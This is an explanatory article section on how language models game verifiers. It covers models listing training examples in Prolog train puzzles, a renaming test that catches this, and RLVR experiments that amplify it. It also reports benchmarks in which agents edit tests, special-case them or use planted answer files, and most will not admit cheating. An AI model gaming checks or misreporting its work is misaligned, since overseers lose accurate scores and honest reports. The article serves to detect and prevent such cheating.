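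A program's comments can describe a different rule from the one its code follows, so checking the program requires reading the code. In one program that Li and colleagues print, the comments describe filling the area inside a purple boundary with blue, but the code colours only the edge of the smallest rectangle around the purple cells.

If a check reveals a mistake, the failing input and its correct output should be added to the given examples for the next round of the search. The revised program then needs to be checked on different inputs, because the model has already seen the correct output for the one that failed.

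## Answers that pass the checker without stating a rule

The unintended rules described so far are at least rules, and some keep giving right answers on new inputs. A model can also pass by simply listing the examples. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, including properties such as colour and length, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule for the eastbound trains in Prolog. A very small puzzle might look like this:

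| Train | Its only car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0, red | East |
| train1 | car1, blue | West |

At least three answers fit:

- A train goes east if it has a red car.
- A train goes east if it has no blue car.
- train0 goes east.

If the intended rule is about red cars, "no blue car" is wrong but still a general rule. It applies to trains the model hasn't seen, and a westbound train whose only car is green would show that it is wrong. "train0 goes east" only records the direction of one train. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so this answer labels train0 east and every other train west, which is correct for both examples. Like the table that stores the two answers to the list puzzle, it reproduces the examples without stating a rule. A verifier that only compares labels accepts the intended rule and both of these answers.

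The instructions don't allow the third one. The puzzles come from a benchmark that *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced. The benchmark's prompt asks for a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, where `Train` stands for any train.

### The renaming test

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by checking the same answer twice:

1. The model sees the original puzzle and gives one answer.
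2. The verifier runs the answer on the original puzzle and checks every label.
3. It gives every train and car a new name, but keeps their properties, their labels and which cars belong to which train. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1.
4. It runs the same answer on the renamed puzzle.
5. If the answer passed the first check and fails the second, it counts as a shortcut.

After the renaming, t1 has a red car and goes east. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer "train0 goes east" now refers to a train that doesn't exist, so t1 is wrongly classified as westbound. The model isn't called again between the two checks, so a failure can't be due to a different second attempt. The test works on closed models because it needs only their answers.

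Some shortcut answers were plain lists of eastbound trains. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, as in "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car1_1, or car2_1", and so on. Each car belongs to only one train, so these answers also list the eastbound trains, but in the required format.

The test detects only answers that depend on names. Any wrong rule about properties, such as "no blue car", passes it. An answer that describes each eastbound train in full, such as "it has a short red car with a railing, or a long white car with solid walls", also passes, so the test probably misses some answers that list the trains without stating a rule.

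### Which models listed the examples

The benchmark has 1,000 test puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table shows results for some of the models. A puzzle counts as solved only if the answer still passes the checker after the renaming.

| Model | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts on hard puzzles | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
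| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 84 instead of 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort.) None of the GPT-4 or Ministral models took shortcuts. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the 500 shortcuts, and more than 90% came from the two harder tiers.

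A checker that accepted the lists would reverse the ranking on the hard puzzles, with GPT-5 nano scoring about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%. The leaderboard that Helff and colleagues published in 2025 gives GPT-5 nano only 2% on these puzzles, so its checker evidently rejected most such lists.

When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, it took more shortcuts to get past the verifier, but it also found many more real rules. On the 500 puzzles in the two harder tiers, it solved about 85 at low effort and 295 at high effort, while its shortcuts rose from none to 82. The increase in real rules was therefore about two and a half times the increase in shortcuts.

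### How a weak verifier shapes training

Helff and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model answers many problems, a verifier scores each answer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier accepts a list instead of a rule, the model can learn to write lists.

To test this, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in their verifier, with one rewarded for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with renamed objects. Throughout training, the researchers scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum score of 10.

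For the copy trained on the weak check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the weak check then kept climbing while its score on the strict check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. The copy trained on the strict check never developed a noticeable gap.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a similar experiment in another domain, where policies written as code determine the right decision. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on weakened verifiers and also used an exact verifier to measure the true score of every answer. In every repeated run, training on one of the weakened verifiers led to a lower true score than training on the exact verifier, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

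Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why the reward can't reveal the problem. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Then

share of all answers that are right = p(1 − q)

Training raises p, the share of answers that pass the checker, regardless of what happens to q, the share of passing answers that don't state a rule. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward increases, but the share of all answers that pass and state a rule falls from 45% to 36%.

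Wrong answers can also reinforce themselves. They push the model to produce more wrong answers in proportion to q, so the push gets stronger as they become more common. What the model learns from right answers may counteract this or make it worse. This feedback loop would fit the gap that opened halfway through Helff and colleagues' experiment and kept growing, although their paper doesn't test that explanation.

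Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect the wrong answers. The same verifier could accept only right answers in one case and some wrong answers in another. Because it gives the same rewards in both cases, training produces the same kind of record, and telling the cases apart requires outside information about which answers are right.

### Whether training explains the shortcuts

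Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning take shortcuts. Their results also show that the training alone isn't sufficient, since both Olmo 3 models had it and took none. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. The researchers attribute this to the longer training, but 13 answers from one model are weak evidence for a trend.

The comparison with other models also has weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its training, so the researchers had to assume which of its models had learned this way. Between 39% and 53% of the Ministral models' answers were not valid Prolog, which left fewer answers that could have been shortcuts. All the puzzles are about trains, so models might behave differently on grids or spreadsheets.

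The training experiment is stronger evidence because only the verifier changed. It shows that training a 7B model on these same puzzles with a weak verifier can lead it to list the examples. It doesn't show that GPT-5 nano learned to do this in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about how verifier errors affect training more generally. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two positions. One is that training works despite such errors and any cheating was already present in the model, and the other is that training amplifies cheating. The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. Random mistakes give the model little to learn from, but a verifier that accepts every list rewards the same trick each time.

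### Deception or a fallback

A model that can't find the rule may list the examples because a list might earn some credit, unlike a blank answer. Helff and colleagues favour this explanation for the larger models, and it is supported by the fact that shortcuts are concentrated on hard puzzles. The benchmark's prompt doesn't appear to offer any way to report failure.

The researchers are more worried about the lists that look like rules, which they think may reflect pressure to hide the shortcut. But the prompt requires a rule in exactly that form, so a model that had given up on finding one and was only following the format would write the same thing. The researchers couldn't read the closed models' reasoning, and the renaming test doesn't measure intent.

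A model that denied having listed the examples when asked directly, or that planned in its reasoning to disguise the list, would be better evidence of deception. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. This makes deception on the train puzzles more plausible but isn't direct evidence of it. A useful experiment would let the model answer "I found no rule". If most of the lists then disappeared, they were probably a fallback.

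### Tests that contradict the instructions

On ordinary programming tasks, it can be hard to tell a cheat from a real solution when both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing a test so that it contradicts the task's written description. For example, a test that correctly expects f(2) = 4 might now expect 5. The model is told to follow the description, so a program can pass only by violating it, and the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

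GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those in a set of self-contained programming problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for a particular test and returned the expected answer, which is close to listing the examples rather than stating a rule.

Models cheated more on easier software tasks, whereas with the trains they cheated more on harder puzzles. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating on a difficult software task may require understanding a lot of code. Listing the eastbound trains, by contrast, takes no more insight in a hard puzzle than in an easy one.

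This method doesn't transfer directly to program induction, where the examples are the only description of the task. If someone changes one output in the list puzzle, a program that makes an exception for it may be an honest attempt to fit the evidence. The method can also misjudge models on ordinary tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that a model given contradictory tests may repair the test and openly report doing so.

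CheatBench instead gives agents tasks that look possible and plants an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. Overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate could also vary widely by type of task. GPT-6 Astra never cheated on the software tasks but always did on tedious calculations. Telling agents not to cheat usually reduced cheating but didn't stop every agent.

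Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Its cheating rates start much lower, at 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither benchmark measures how often models doing program induction list the examples instead of stating a rule, so a low cheating rate on either one doesn't justify skipping the checks below.

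### What a harness can change

The remedies reject different kinds of answer:

| Remedy | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the objects | Lists that use names | Wrong rules, and lists that describe each example by its properties |
| Test on fresh or hidden examples | Most lists and many wrong rules | Wrong rules that happen to fit the new examples |
| Limit constants and length | Long lists | Short exceptions |
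| Allow the model to report failure | Nothing directly, but it gives the model an alternative to a list | Lists that the model writes anyway |

Renaming is the check that takes the least work when the objects have arbitrary names, because it needs no new answers and only one more run of the program. It doesn't work for the list puzzle, because the numbers in [5, 2, 8] are not labels.

Testing on fresh examples works in more cases. In the list puzzle, the harness can catch a simple table of stored answers without having the correct output, because the table returns nothing for [6, 3, 1]. Yes-or-no puzzles need several fresh examples. A program that only stores a list of the eastbound trains labels every new train west, so it will be right about half the time if half the new trains go west. One fresh train therefore has only a 50% chance of exposing the program, but ten random ones have a 99.9%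 chance.

If fresh examples aren't available, the harness can hide some of the existing ones. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided much of that loss, though models could still write code to fit particular tests. In program induction, hiding examples makes sense only when there are plenty of them.

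*When Is Program Structure Required?* (2026) illustrates limits on constants and length. The model sees six pairs of strings and has to explain them with at most five replacement rules. Each rule can replace one to three characters with up to three others, which leaves little room to store whole answers. The right limit depends on the task. The program from the first section that turns NY into New York is a lookup table, so any limit strict enough to ban tables would reject it. Needing another line for every example is a good warning sign that a program is storing answers, since most real rules stay the same length.

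When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These tasks were impossible, so stopping was always the right choice. On solvable tasks, a model might give up too early, though the researchers report that this drawback was relatively small.

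A stricter prompt can help too. On a set of self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt. That fell to 1% with a prompt that told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to tailor its code to the tests. With the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time. For program induction, a similar prompt could tell the model not to refer to individual examples and to answer "no rule found" if it can't find one.

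A harness that shows the model earlier attempts should leave out any lists, even if it marks them as rejected. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Those agents were working on other tasks, but an evolutionary search that puts old programs into its prompts could spread lists in the same way.

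In training, the verifier matters more than the prompt. If a list earns full reward and an honest "no rule found" earns nothing, the model will learn to produce lists whatever the instructions say. The verifier should therefore reject lists, as the renamed check did for the 7B model. When it is impractical to run a strict check on every answer, checking a sample may be enough. In an experiment with a language model, Moya and colleagues checked only some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, which reduced wrong answers and increased right ones.
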